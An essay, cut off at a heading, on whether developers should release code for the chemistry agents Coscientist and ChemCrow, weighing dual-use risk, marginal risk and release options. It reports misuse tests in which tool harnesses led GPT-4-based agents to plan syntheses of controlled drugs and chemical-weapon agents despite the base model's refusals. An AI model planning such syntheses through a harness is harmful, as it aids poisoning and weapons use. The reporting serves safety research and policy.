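# Whether to Release the Code of AI Chemistry Agents That Could Assist Dangerous Synthesis

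## What a chemistry agent is and what releasing its code makes public

A chemistry agent is a language model that carries out chemistry tasks over several steps by calling other programs, known as tools, to search the literature, plan syntheses or run laboratory equipment. Ramos, Collison and White (2024), in *A review of large language models and autonomous agents in chemistry*, similarly define agents as language models with tools for interacting with their surroundings. Two of the earliest, Coscientist and ChemCrow, were described in preprints in April 2023. A group at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh built Coscientist, and researchers at EPFL in Lausanne, the University of Rochester, IBM and elsewhere built ChemCrow.

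Chemists hope that such agents will help them find medicines and materials faster, but the same agent could help someone make a poison or an illegal drug. Research and tools that can serve both beneficial and harmful ends are called dual-use. Academic developers normally publish their code so that others can check the results and build on them. Publishing the code of a dual-use agent also gives it to people whose purposes nobody has checked, so the developers have to decide whether to publish all, part or none of it. That decision depends first on what the agent contains.

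### The parts of an agent

A chemistry agent is built around a base model, the language model that reads each request and writes out the next step. (Ramos and colleagues use "base model" more narrowly, for a model that has had only its first round of training.) The team that builds the agent rarely makes the base model. Coscientist and ChemCrow both ran on GPT-4, which OpenAI keeps on its own servers, so the teams' software reached it over the internet. The team contributes the harness, which consists of the prompts and software that connect the base model to its tools and steer its steps.

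Coscientist's harness starts from a planner prompt, a standing set of instructions that GPT-4 receives before the user's request. The prompt gives the model four commands, which search the web, run a calculation, consult technical documentation and carry out an experiment (Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues, *Autonomous chemical research with large language models*, 2023). The model writes a command, ordinary software executes it, and the output goes back to the model as the next message. ChemCrow runs a similar cycle, described in *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools* (Bran, Cox and colleagues, 2024). GPT-4 writes a thought about the state of the task, then names a tool and its input. Text generation pauses while the program runs the tool, and the result returns to the model as an observation.

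Coscientist uses a second language model for web searches, which turns the request into search queries, opens pages and sends back an answer. Boiko and colleagues tested how much this helps by asking several models how to make seven common compounds. Every model without web access got ibuprofen wrong. GPT-4 with web search gave a passing answer for ibuprofen and received the top score in every trial for four other compounds, though it did worse than some of the other models on two very common ones.

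Document search finds the short relevant passage in a long equipment manual. The software converts each section of the manual into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, does the same with the model's question, and retrieves the sections whose numbers are closest to the question's. This gives the model information that its training data lacked. For example, one heating and shaking unit in the Coscientist experiments came onto the market after GPT-4's training data ended. The model first wrote a wrong command for it, then retrieved the manual and corrected the command, and the robot ran the corrected program successfully. Code execution also helps the model correct mistakes, by returning any error message to it for another attempt. The programs run in an isolated environment, where they cannot damage the user's computer.

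Coscientist planned syntheses mainly from what it found on the web. In the experiments on two standard reactions, about half of the pages it retrieved came from Wikipedia. ChemCrow, by contrast, has 18 tools that chemists and programmers designed for particular jobs. Some translate a compound's name into a machine-readable structure or look up its price. Others predict the product of a reaction, or work backwards from a target compound to a route and convert the route into steps for a robot.

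The last part is the link to a laboratory. Coscientist wrote working code for a liquid handler, a robot that moves measured volumes of liquid between small wells, and for a cloud laboratory, a facility that customers operate remotely by sending it code. In the liquid-handler experiments, a person still moved the plates by hand. ChemCrow sent procedures for making an insect repellent and three catalysts to IBM's RoboRXN robot platform, and all four syntheses gave the expected compound. When the platform rejected a procedure as incomplete, the agent revised it until the platform accepted it.

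### One request, from prompt to planned experiment

*Emergent autonomous scientific research capabilities of large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and Gomes, 2023), the Coscientist preprint, includes the agent's log for a harmless request to make aspirin. The log shows how the agent's parts work together.

1. The planner's first output is a web search for the reaction. The search module returns a paragraph that names the starting materials and explains how the product separates from the mixture.
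2. The planner then writes a few lines of Python that work out how much of each starting material a small batch needs. For simplicity the calculation assumes that nothing goes to waste.
3. The code module runs the program and returns the amounts.
4. The planner restates the amounts and requests the cloud laboratory's documentation for a suitable procedure.

The log ends there, with a reaction, a set of amounts and a query about how to instruct the laboratory. Nobody made any aspirin. A chemistry student with a search engine and a calculator could do each of these steps. The agent linked them without a person in between. Bran and colleagues say something similar about ChemCrow, that a person with access to its tools could use them one at a time and would probably get the same result.

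### Chemistry agents in 2025 and 2026

Agents have since moved from demonstrations to industrial research. Molecule.one runs an agent named Maria together with its own automated laboratory, and in December 2025 it announced a project with the chemical manufacturer Grace. OpenAI's *A near-autonomous AI chemist improves a challenging reaction in medicinal chemistry* (2026) describes a project in which OpenAI and Molecule.one connected GPT-5.4 to Maria. The model generated and ranked thousands of research proposals. Human chemists chose four, and the laboratory ran 10,080 reactions in two rounds for one of them. The average yield of a reaction that drug chemists use rose from 16.6% to 25.2%. OpenAI calls the work near-autonomous because people wrote the prompts that steered and graded the proposals, corrected experimental plans, prepared materials and repeated key experiments by hand.

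Molecule.one has also worked with Google DeepMind. According to the trade report *Google DeepMind and Molecule.one develop new chemical process with AI*, the two companies invented and confirmed a new chemical process in 31 days, and they say they did so "near-autonomously".

Biologists have similar arrangements. In OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), GPT-5 used the cloud laboratory of the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks and cut the cost of producing a protein by 40%. *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026) describes laboratories where robots and AI run experiments around the clock, on subjects from batteries to cancer therapies.

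Other recent agents do only computational work. In October 2026 the Acceleration Consortium, a research network at the University of Toronto, presented El Agente Quntur, an agent for quantum-chemical calculations. A month later, *Agentic Cheminformatics with Google Antigravity* (Tsangalidou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced "Cheminformatics Skills", a set of add-ons that let Antigravity, Google's general platform for software agents, search for compounds and propose new ones. A chemistry agent of this kind is a general-purpose agent with a small package of chemistry add-ons, and that package may be all its developer has available to release.

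Chemistry agents are not yet fully independent. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Molecular LLM Agents*, sorted 58 papers into four levels of independence. Agents at the first level follow fixed workflows or assist a person, and those at the second revise their plans based on computed results. The third level, where the survey places Coscientist, requires physical experiments whose results feed back into the agent's work. An agent at the fourth level would set its own research agenda, but none of the 58 papers describes one. Some developers deliberately limit an agent's authority. The agent in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) chooses measurements and interprets data in an automated laboratory, but any action that changes the laboratory's state needs authorization and validation and must leave an auditable record.

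### What a developer can publish or hold back

"The code" of an agent is a bundle of separable items, and a developer can decide on each one separately.

| Item | What a reader could do with it |
|---|---|
| Harness code | Run the agent, change any step, connect other tools or another base model |
| Prompts | Obtain the behaviour that the developers reached by trial and error, and reuse it in a different harness |
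| Tool connections | Call the same outside services, given an account with each, and see which services the developers found useful |
| Document indexes | Give a model working knowledge of equipment that its training data did not cover |
| Run logs | Check the developers' claims without running anything, and follow how the agent solved each task |
| Built-in checks | Add the same screening to another agent, study what it covers, or delete it from a private copy |

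Some of these items are less useful on their own than they seem. A reader could rebuild a document index for a robot whose manual is public, so releasing the index only saves some work. Tool connections rely on services that other organisations control. Several of ChemCrow's tools depend on IBM's reaction-prediction service, which is free but requires registration. Another tool needs commercial software. The RoboRXN robots belong to IBM, so someone with all of ChemCrow's code would still not have a robot.

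Run logs carry an easily overlooked risk because they record results as well as methods. A log of the aspirin request is harmless, but publishing one from a misuse test could reveal the information the developers meant to withhold, even if they never release the code.

Built-in checks are safety tests inside the agent's own code. ChemCrow's check compares a requested molecule with lists of controlled chemicals and stops the run if it finds a match. The most important of these lists come from the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans chemical weapons. Its three schedules list toxic chemicals and their precursors (the substances used to make them), which are together called scheduled chemicals. The treaty bans any toxic chemical that someone intends to use as a weapon, whether or not it is scheduled, but a check that only compares names or structures with a list cannot test for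 intent.

The table has no row for the base model because most chemistry agents do not include one. The published code connects to a model through an account that the user supplies, and switching to another model usually takes only a small change to the code. ChemCrow, for example, uses LangChain, a software framework that provides a standard way to connect to many models. A user can also choose an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. The company behind a hosted model can refuse requests, watch for misuse and close accounts, but the harness does not include any of these protections.

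In 2023, agents performed much worse when their model was changed. Falcon-40B, then among the best open models, failed most of the synthesis questions that Boiko and colleagues set, and GPT-3.5 often ignored the required output format. Those results are weak evidence of how the open-weight models of 2026 would perform. Researchers also have good scientific reasons to want the option of switching to an open model. A company can alter or retire a hosted model at any time, which makes old results hard to reproduce. Bran and colleagues name open models as a possible remedy, though they reason less well.

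### From full release to hosted access

The release options differ in how much leaves the developer's control. Full release means publishing all the code, prompts and data needed to reproduce the agent. Partial release means publishing a simplified version of the agent or only some of its tools. With managed access, the developer or someone acting for it checks each applicant's identity and purpose before sharing code or data. With hosted access, people use the agent on the developer's servers and never receive the code, so the developer can record requests, fix faults and block users.

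One project can combine several of these. The Coscientist team postponed full release, published a simpler implementation, and let the journal's reviewers use the agent through a web application. The ChemCrow team published a version without some of its tools.

Unlike the other options, publication cannot be undone. A developer who withholds code can still publish it later. Once the code is public, anyone can copy it, and the developer has no list of the people who did. Deleting the original repository leaves those copies in place, and a stricter licence normally binds only later versions. If someone finds a flaw in a built-in check after release, the developer can fix the official version but cannot make anyone install it. Managed access shares some of these problems, since an approved applicant can leak the code, but the developer at least knows who was given access.

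Released code is permanent, but parts of the working agent depend on outside services whose providers can withdraw access. If IBM closed an account, that user's copy of ChemCrow would lose its reaction predictions until the user found a substitute.

How much this matters depends on marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what people could already do without it. The comparison has to include textbooks, search engines, the base model alone, the separate chemistry tools and the agents that others have already published. A harness that duplicates all of these adds little risk. The estimate can also change after release. Better public tools lower it because the harness then offers less that is new. A better base model can raise it because users can run an old harness with a model that didn't exist when the developers made their decision.

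## The Coscientist team's case for withholding code

The Coscientist team had very little experience to draw on when deciding whether to release the agent's code. OpenAI announced GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and Daniil Boiko, Robert MacKnight and Gabe Gomes had their preprint ready four weeks later. Gomes led the research group at Carnegie Mellon, and Boiko and MacKnight were his doctoral students. The team described the agent in detail but did not publish its code, citing safety.

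### How the promise of release changed

Citing safety concerns, Boiko and colleagues wrote in the preprint's data availability statement that data, code and prompts would follow "in the later versions of this work." They set no date or condition for the release. Until then, readers had the worked examples in the appendices.

A later version, published in *Nature* on 20 December 2023, did not include the full code. Boiko and colleagues wrote that they would release everything only "after the development of US regulations" on AI and its scientific applications. This condition, which the team could not fulfil by itself, replaced an open-ended promise. The team also moved the misuse test from the main text to the supplementary information.

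In place of full release, the team provided three things:

- a simpler implementation, which might not produce the same results but lets readers study the approach;
- generated outputs, in the form of example experiments that include code the agent wrote and the cloud laboratory ran;
- a web application for the journal's reviewers, who could use it to check the paper's statements.

The team explained the design in its *Nature* paper but withheld the finished software and the exact wording of the prompts.

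### The test with 11 dangerous requests

The safety concern rested partly on a small misuse test that Boiko and MacKnight designed and ran for the preprint. They asked the agent to make compounds from Schedules I and II, the two strictest categories of controlled drugs in US law, and from a list of known chemical weapon agents. For each compound, they recorded whether the agent researched and planned a synthesis. Nobody tried any of the plans in a laboratory.

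The agent offered a synthesis for four of the 11 requests (36%) and then tried to look up documentation for carrying it out. It refused the other seven, two immediately and five only after a web search returned information about the substance. Boiko and colleagues called the 36% alarming, but the five late refusals worried them more, because a refusal that depends on search results is no more reliable than those results. They also expected the agent to miss many lesser-known harmful compounds.

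The four plans show that GPT-4's safeguards did not reliably stop an agent built on it from planning the synthesis of controlled substances, and even one plan would have shown this. The 36% rate (four of 11 compounds) is much less informative. The compounds were not a random sample of dangerous requests, and even if they had been, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 11% to 69%.

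The count also does not show how many of the plans would have worked. The agent made chemical mistakes on harmless requests too. For example, the product in its plan for the sweetener aspartame lacked part of the molecule. The reported results include no comparison with GPT-4 alone or with an ordinary web search, so they cannot show how much the harness added, which is what a decision about releasing it depends on.

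*Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (Lee, Sriram and Erichson, 2026) makes this comparison for five other scientific agents. The team put 50 harmful chemistry requests to four newer GPT models, with and without each agent's harness. With GPT-5.2, one harness raised the share of plainly worded requests that drew at least one harmful answer in three tries from 2% to 72%. The same harness made no difference with GPT-6-Luna. Since refusals depend on the combination of model and harness, the 2023 Coscientist figure is a poor guide to how the same code would behave with a 2026 model, which might refuse more or less often.

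### Why waiting made sense in 2023

The best argument for the team's decision holds even if the 36% figure is inaccurate. In April 2023 the team knew that its agent would sometimes plan a dangerous synthesis, and it had no reliable way to prevent this. Since the team could not undo a release, the cautious choice was to wait, even though this would inconvenience other chemists for some months. Waiting also gave the companies that make base models time to improve their safeguards, which the team publicly urged them to do.

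Coscientist could also send its plans to laboratory equipment. Gomes told Chemistry World that "absolutely nothing" prevented a user from running it fully autonomously, though he advised keeping a person involved in tasks with unknown risks. In the preprint, Boiko and colleagues argued that a fully monitored cloud laboratory is safer than a machine that is merely controlled remotely, because the major cloud-laboratory companies screen and monitor what their customers do. Withholding the complete code makes it harder for someone to connect Coscientist to a privately owned robot, where no company would monitor its use.

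Gomes gave a further reason in The Cognitive Revolution's *Breaking Boundaries*, a podcast interview recorded soon after the *Nature* paper appeared. He feared that a single case of misuse could lead people to reject the technology along with all its benefits. He also said that he had slept badly for months because of what the system might make possible. This worry did not make him an opponent of scientific AI. In the same interview he argued against holding back the development of language models, and in the university's announcement, Duffy (2023), in *CMU-Designed Artificially Intelligent Coscientist Automates Scientific Discovery*, quotes him as believing that the benefits "far outweigh the negatives". He added that developers have a duty to provide fail-safes. His position was that a technology he wanted to spread quickly should spread with protections, and in December 2023 he did not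 think the protections were good enough. He credited cloud laboratories with keeping detailed records of every experiment, for example, but called the existing safety measures far from sufficient. (Gomes also disclosed that he advises Emerald Cloud Lab as its AI scientific expert.)

### What withholding still protects

In their *Nature* statement, Boiko and colleagues said that full release would have to wait, but that readers could reproduce the outcomes with publicly available frameworks for building agents. This helps scientists who want to check the work, but it weakens the case for withholding the code. If a well-meaning chemist can rebuild Coscientist from public tools, so can someone who wants to misuse it, and withholding the code prevents less misuse when rebuilding is easier.

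Building such a system was evidently not very hard for experts. According to The Cognitive Revolution, Boiko built the first working prototype in less than a day, when the team had to write most of the supporting software itself. Others soon built comparable systems. *ChemAgents*, the system in *A multi-agent-driven robotic AI chemist enabling autonomous chemical research on demand* (2024), uses the open-weight model Llama-3-70B to plan and run multi-step experiments with little human involvement. The available open-weight models have improved since. Yang, Chen and Evans (2026) found that open-source models can match commercial ones on materials science benchmarks, but materials science is a neighbouring field, so this does not prove the same for synthesis planning.

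Without the code, a would-be misuser still has to put time and effort into turning a one-day prototype into a finished agent. Gomes said that the team worked hard on the prompts and compared many versions to get consistent results, and that searching the long equipment manuals was a serious problem. Boiko was unusually well equipped to solve it because he had worked as a machine-learning engineer on search while studying for a master's degree in organic chemistry. Someone without those skills would gain more from a ready-made agent than another expert would. But that person might well be unable to do the laboratory work, in which case lack of the code would not be the main obstacle.

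The prompts are probably less valuable now. The team tuned them to how GPT-4 behaved in 2023, and a newer model is likely to need different instructions, or fewer. Developers can now start from a general-purpose agent and add chemistry tools to it, as Google did with Antigravity.

Gomes has suggested the team is protecting more than prompts. He told The Cognitive Revolution that a version of Coscientist was openly available on GitHub, but that many of the things that worried him most were not available anywhere. If those things include abilities the paper does not describe, withholding them could matter a good deal. Outsiders cannot judge this because he did not say what those things were.

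The team also set a precedent by showing that academics could publish an important agent in a leading journal and still withhold the full code for safety reasons. That precedent remains valuable even if this particular code no longer matters much, because the next agent may be more dangerous. The drawback is that a team with a product to sell could cite safety to keep its code from competitors. The Bradford Era's *Coscientist uses artificial intelligence to enhance chemistry research* (2023) reported that Boiko and Gomes were building a startup to commercialise the technology, and Gomes said in the podcast that their company would offer a version with guardrails. There is no evidence that these plans influenced the decision. The team had raised safety in April, when it declared no competing interests, and a guarded commercial service fits its argument, since customers would not receive the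 code. Still, commercial interest and caution were both reasons to keep the code private, and readers cannot separate the two.

These reasons were enough to justify a delay in 2023, when nobody knew how capable such agents would become and waiting a few months did little harm. They are a weak justification for withholding the same code indefinitely. By late 2026, withholding it helps mainly by leaving less skilled people to do work the code would save them, and by keeping back whatever undisclosed abilities Gomes had in mind. If the team cites those abilities to defend continued withholding, it would need to describe them at least in general terms or let an independent assessor examine them.

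### Checking results without the code

Withholding code first hurts scientists who want to verify the work. During a dispute over a Google DeepMind paper that *Nature* had also published, an opinion piece in Undark questioned how anyone can verify research without having the tools. *Nature* had defended publishing that paper without all its code, saying that its policy lets editors decide whether authors must release everything.

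The Coscientist reviewers could use the web application to try the agent themselves, which is more than many reviewers of software papers do. But they were a few people checking the work before publication, and their access doesn't help later readers who doubt the results.

The simpler implementation does not fill this gap. If a reader runs it and gets worse results than the paper reports, they cannot tell whether the original claim is wrong or the simpler version is just weaker, as the team warned it might be. Rebuilding the agent with a public framework can show that the general idea works, as other groups have since done with their own systems, but it cannot confirm the particular scores and comparisons in the paper. Duffy describes Coscientist's work as fully traceable and reproducible because the system documents each step. That is true for people who have the records and the system,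 but everyone else has only the published examples.

Withholding code hinders safety research in the same way. Lee and colleagues could measure how five harnesses changed a model's refusals because they could run the harnesses. No outsider can do this for the full version of Coscientist without the team's help, so the main public evidence about its misuse is still its developers' 11-request test. Someone deciding whether the code is now safe to release would want much better evidence, which is harder to get while the code is withheld.

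### Waiting for US regulation

The condition in the *Nature* paper has some advantages. It takes the final judgement away from a team that has a commercial interest in the outcome and, as Gomes acknowledges, no training in policy. It also rests on the sensible idea that society should have rules for dangerous uses of AI in science before powerful tools become freely available.

The condition is hard to apply as a test for release, though. The statement does not specify which rules would count, whether they must be binding, or whether they must cover chemistry agents. Congress could pass an AI law that never mentions scientific software, which would arguably meet the condition without changing the risk. The agent could also become harmless by comparison with public tools, and the code would still be withheld by default if Congress had not acted.

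A government can also withdraw its rules. President Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023, two months before the *Nature* paper appeared. It directed federal agencies to develop evaluations of AI systems, with biological capabilities among the priorities, and Gomes praised it as a good path forward. The team evidently did not consider it sufficient, since the paper still describes regulation as something to come. The next administration revoked the order in January 2025, 15 months after it was signed. If the team had released the code because of the order, the code would have stayed public after the revocation. Whether any US regulation since then would satisfy the team's condition is a question of law, but the condition's wording leaves that decision to the team.

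When the podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, asked Gomes under what conditions he would be comfortable releasing the code, Gomes said he did not know how to answer. He named no safeguard or test result that would be enough, though he noted that governments had moved faster than he expected and that AI companies were taking the problem more seriously. This was an honest answer in a fast-moving field, but it means the reference to regulation was closer to a hope than to a rule that the team or anyone else could follow.

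### What the team has argued since

The team does not appear to have announced a full release by December 2026, though it could have added material to its public repository without announcing it. In later interviews, Gomes and MacKnight have talked mainly about evaluation and responsible use. They told Smith (2025), in *Team Provides a Roadmap for Large Language Models in Chemical Research*, that current methods for evaluating language models in chemistry were insufficient and that they had co-founded a consultancy to improve evaluation. They also want tests built on information that appeared after a model's training, so that the model cannot recall the answers. They were discussing whether chemists can trust these systems, and did not mention the withheld code.

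Gomes also advised the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy on the risks and benefits of such systems for part of 2023 and 2024. In March 2026, in Scientific American's *The chemist who taught AI to run the lab*, he said that new technologies can be misused and that "it's up to society to minimize the downsides". His remark is consistent with waiting for regulation but is no more specific.

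Gomes and MacKnight set out their current views on dangerous capabilities most fully in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, written with Pannu, Bloomfield and others. The article covers models that are trained on biological data or can manipulate it. It recommends that developers evaluate these models before deployment and compare the results with thresholds set in advance. Each threshold should have a planned response, such as removing dangerous knowledge from the model, giving access only to particular users, or asking a government to weigh the risks and benefits. The article also recommends considering marginal risk, for instance by comparing the models with search engines. It notes that academic norms favour open release of code and model weights, which makes oversight harder.

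This kind of condition is better than the one in the *Nature* paper because a developer can run an evaluation without waiting for a legislature, and outsiders can argue about whether the threshold is right. Pannu and colleagues still want governments involved, mainly to help set standards for the evaluations. They expect developers to revise the thresholds as technology changes, so a decision to withhold would come up for review.

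Their approach would need adjustment for chemistry agents. They ask evaluators to look first for capabilities that could lead to pandemics, and they give toxins lower priority because the harm does not spread from person to person. That ranking would place an agent that helps with chemical weapons below a model that helps design a transmissible virus, although the agent could still help kill many people. A chemistry threshold would therefore have to specify how much extra help with toxic chemicals is too much. Neither Gomes nor MacKnight appears to have proposed such a threshold for Coscientist.

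## The ChemCrow team's case for releasing code

The ChemCrow team had to decide whether to release its agent's code in the same year as the Coscientist team, and it published a working but incomplete version. At first, the ChemCrow team shared the Coscientist team's worry about misuse. A year later, it argued that the agent was about as risky as the separate tools the agent connects, most of which chemists could already use.

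### How the team's position changed

In the June 2023 version of their preprint *ChemCrow*, Bran, Cox and colleagues (2023) announced the release of the main agent with 10 of its 13 tools, but held back the complete code because of safety concerns. They warned in the abstract of a "significant risk of misuse", and explained in a section on dual use that a base model's safeguards become fragile once it has tools. For instance, in one of their 12 example tasks, GPT-4 alone declined a request about making a controlled drug, but ChemCrow answered it. They also considered a case involving a nerve agent and concluded that someone could use the system maliciously "with relative ease".

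By October 2023 the team had removed both the warning and the section on dual use. Bran and colleagues now described 18 tools, including a group of safety tools, and had released 12 of them. They gave no reason for leaving out the rest. The public version had gained two tools since June, but the number of unreleased tools had doubled from three to six.

In the journal paper, published in May 2024, Bran and colleagues wrote that ChemCrow's risks are similar to those of the individual open-source tools, so "extensive mitigation strategies are not currently essential". They added that developers should consider such measures if new tools bring notable new risks. The October preprint did not contain this argument.

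The team gives a different reason for the missing tools in its public code repository, ur-whitelab's *Chemcrow* (2023). It attributes their absence to "API usage restrictions", the limits other companies set on the use of their software interfaces, and warns that the public version will not reproduce the paper's results.

| Document | What the team published | What it wrote about risk or missing tools |
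|---|---|---|
| Preprint, June 2023 | Main agent and 10 of 13 tools | Complete code withheld for safety; significant risk of misuse |
| Preprint, October 2023 | Main agent and 12 of 18 tools | No reason for the missing tools; no section on dual use |
| Journal paper, May 2024 | Archived copy of the public code, cited in the references | Risks similar to those of the separate tools |
| Repository page | Installable package without all the paper's tools | Tools missing because of other providers' restrictions |

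The explanation on the repository page is plausible for at least some of the tools. In the October preprint, the team thanked IBM's chemistry group for limited access to the robot platform, which IBM had granted only for the syntheses in the paper. Another tool runs on proprietary software from NextMove. The team could not have released either of these to the public, regardless of its views on safety.

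Both reasons may have applied in June 2023, but none of these documents links either reason to a particular tool. ChemCrow is therefore a poor model for other developers deciding which tools to leave out. If the restrictions explain every missing tool, the team never had to identify and remove dangerous ones.

### The argument from tools already public

The reasoning in the journal paper takes up only a few sentences. Written out in full as a case for release, it runs as follows:

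1. The tools that ChemCrow connects are already available to the public.
2. A person with access to these tools could use them one at a time and would probably get the same result.
3. Publishing the agent therefore adds little to what a misuser could already do.
4. Publishing it also helps chemists and lets other researchers examine it.
5. Developers should publish an agent when doing so adds little risk and brings real benefits.
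6. The team should therefore publish ChemCrow, and reconsider if new tools change the risk.

Bran and colleagues state the second premise almost in these words, and their remark about similar risks amounts to the third. They also favour open science because it allows "broad oversight and feedback from the research community". They do not state the fifth premise. They use the argument to explain why ChemCrow needs few safeguards, which is slightly different from defending its release.

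The ChemCrow team also makes its remark about similar risks under the heading "Unintended risks", in a passage mostly about laboratory accidents. An untrained person who follows a bad procedure faces much the same danger whether it came from an agent or from a separate planning program. Deliberate misuse is a different problem. The team removed its section on misuse, and the journal paper has no replacement. Extending the argument to misuse is natural but needs a separate defence.

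#### Public synthesis planners

Synthesis planners, programs that work backwards from a target compound to a route, provide the best support for the first premise. They existed well before ChemCrow, and some of the best known are free. The Coley Group's *Software* page describes ASKCOS, a suite of open-source planning tools from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The group also runs a free web version. More than 35,000 chemists have used ASKCOS, and at least 15 pharmaceutical and chemical companies have installed it. AiZynthFinder, which the ChemCrow team cites, is another open-source planner.

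ChemCrow plans routes no better than programs like these, because it uses one of them. It sends the target molecule to IBM's planner, and a language model then rewrites the output in ordinary English. IBM's software produced the route in the June preprint's main example, a plan for a common cholesterol drug. Bran and colleagues wrote that a better planner would improve the agent's results. Someone who wanted only a route could therefore have used a planner directly.

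The first premise is less accurate for the full agent, which included the proprietary tools. Bran and colleagues allow for this by saying a person could get the same result "provided they had access". The premise is much more accurate for the public version, so the argument supports the team's partial release more strongly than full release.

The public repository now also offers reaction-prediction and planning tools that users can run on their own computers, without an IBM account. This helps researchers who find IBM's service slow or cannot get access to it, but it also means that IBM can no longer stop misuse by closing an account.

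### What the combination adds

The second premise is hard to reconcile with other claims in the paper. Bran and colleagues say that ChemCrow lowers barriers for non-experts and that "new capabilities emerge" when GPT-4 has tools. They built the agent because experimental chemists often lack the computing skills to combine the existing programs, each of which takes time to learn. If chemists need an agent to combine the tools, the agent gives its users something the separate tools do not.

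Both claims can be true. The second premise is about the best result a skilled user could get, while the claim about barriers is about how many people can get that result and how much work it takes. An agent could let many more people reach that result without improving it. The amount of misuse depends on both how good the best result is and how many people can reach it, so the third premise does not follow from the second. The argument needs a further premise, that the people who could plan a synthesis only with the agent's help are unlikely to do serious harm with the plan.

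The best reply to concerns about misuse is that planning is only one of the barriers to dangerous synthesis. ChemCrow makes software easier to use, but someone still has to obtain the materials, do the laboratory work and survive it. The team wrote in June 2023, when it was still worried about misuse, that experiments require thorough laboratory experience. On this view, a complete novice could not carry out ChemCrow's plan, and an experienced chemist could have made it without help.

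This reply is weakest for people between these two groups, such as a chemist with good laboratory skills but little software experience, who is the kind of user the team had in mind. This person can look up a published method for a well-known compound. The agent would help more with unfamiliar compounds, where expert judges also most clearly preferred ChemCrow to GPT-4 alone. But that comparison does not measure the added risk, because the team did not test chemists who had the same tools without the agent.

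A second reply is that, as with Coscientist, withholding the code would not have kept the barrier in place for long. The team built ChemCrow with LangChain, which was already public, and used a cycle of thoughts and tool calls that other researchers had published, so a competent programmer could have assembled something similar. By late 2026, much of this work is available ready-made. Zitnik Lab's *Rxn Chemistry Tools*, a documentation page from a Harvard research group, describes a finished connection to IBM's reaction-prediction service. Because the combination is now public as well as the parts, the argument for releasing an agent like ChemCrow is stronger than it was in 2023.

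ChemCrow contributed to this change. The software directory Glama lists ChemCrow's code among the components of ChemMCP, a later open toolkit for chemistry. Each release makes the next one look less significant, because the next developer can point to more public tools. If every developer compares a new agent only with what is already available, each release can add little risk while the total keeps growing. A single developer can fairly answer that holding back one agent achieves little when others publish theirs. That answer was less convincing in mid-2023, when ChemCrow was one of the first chemistry agents and very few others existed.

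The team's condition about new tools has a practical weakness too. Bran and colleagues designed ChemCrow to make adding tools easy and published it under the MIT licence, which lets anyone modify and redistribute the code. By April 2025, GitHub users had made 107 copies of the repository. The team can decline to add a dangerous tool to its own version, but it cannot apply the condition to other people's copies. The condition also does not cover improvements in the base model.

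The argument therefore works well for the version the team released, most of which a determined programmer could have assembled from public parts. It does not show that every agent built from public tools is safe to publish. To show that, developers would need evidence of how much combining the tools helps people who could not have used them separately.

### What open code gives science

The fourth premise, that release brings real benefits, also needs support, because even a small added risk has to be worth taking. Open code benefits science in four main ways.

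Readers can only partly check the ChemCrow team's results. The team published records of all its experiments, so readers can follow each step, but it warns that the public package gives different results, so nobody can fully repeat the experiments with it.

Outsiders notice mistakes that developers miss, and detailed records make this easier. In one example from the June preprint, ChemCrow concluded that a drug was cheaper to buy than to make after comparing the price of one milligram of the drug with the price of much larger amounts of the ingredients. Bran and colleagues reported this mistake themselves, but a reader with the record could have found it too.

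They also found that an automated grader could not reliably catch such errors. In the journal paper's tests, GPT-4 gave higher grades to the fluent answers of GPT-4 without tools, while human chemists preferred ChemCrow's more accurate ones. A developer who relied on the automated grades would have wrongly concluded that ChemCrow was worse than GPT-4 alone. Other researchers can find such mistakes only if they have the answers or can generate their own.

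Open code lets outside researchers test an agent's safety, as Lee and colleagues did, which gives safety-minded developers a reason to publish. The benefit depends on whether the developers and others act on the findings.

A laboratory that cannot afford commercial software can install ChemCrow or use the free version of ASKCOS. But in its standard form ChemCrow needs a paid OpenAI account, and the tools that users can run themselves need a computer with a graphics processor. A hosted service may suit a small laboratory better than code, because it requires no special hardware and little technical skill. Access for poorer laboratories is therefore a more direct argument for free use than for open code.

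### AlphaFold 3 and the cost of missing code

On 8 May 2024, the day the ChemCrow paper came out, *Nature* published a paper on AlphaFold 3, a much more famous system, without its code. AlphaFold is Google DeepMind's series of AI models for predicting the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind developed with its sister company Isomorphic Labs, also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. DeepMind had released the code of AlphaFold 2, and other scientists had built a great deal on it. For AlphaFold 3, it offered a free website for non-commercial use and a description of the algorithms in pseudocode, an outline that a computer cannot run.

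The dispute over AlphaFold 3 is a well-documented example of what scientists lose when a developer withholds code, though AlphaFold 3 is a prediction model and not an agent.

#### What reviewers and users could not do

Ten scientists set out the objections in an open letter to *Nature*. One of them, Roland Dunbrack of Fox Chase Cancer Center, had reviewed the paper. Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues write in *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility* that he repeatedly asked for the code and never received it.

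GEN's *AlphaFold 3 angst limited accessibility stirs outcry from researchers* adds that Dunbrack told the editors it would be a mistake to publish without code, and that they did not show him the revised paper before it appeared.

The website did not make up for the missing code. At first it allowed each user 10 predictions a day, and DeepMind later raised the limit to 20. Dunbrack told GEN that this was enough for a cell biologist interested in one pair of proteins, but not for researchers who develop methods and need to run many predictions.

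The website also accepted only a fixed list of small molecules, so users could not test one of the paper's central claims by entering a new drug-like compound. Wankowicz and colleagues estimated that turning the pseudocode into working software would take months, and doubted that anyone could fully validate the result without better access to the original.

Researchers also lost the chance to study when the model fails. Mohammed AlQuraishi of Columbia University had led OpenFold, an open reconstruction of AlphaFold 2. He told GEN that his group had used it to test how AlphaFold handles unfamiliar structures, and had found it quite robust. Stephanie Wankowicz told Science News, in *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions*, that the same reconstruction had shown that AlphaFold 2 memorises structures and uses them to predict similar ones. Scientists can investigate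 this disagreement because they have a version of AlphaFold 2 that they can retrain and inspect.

#### Safety or commerce

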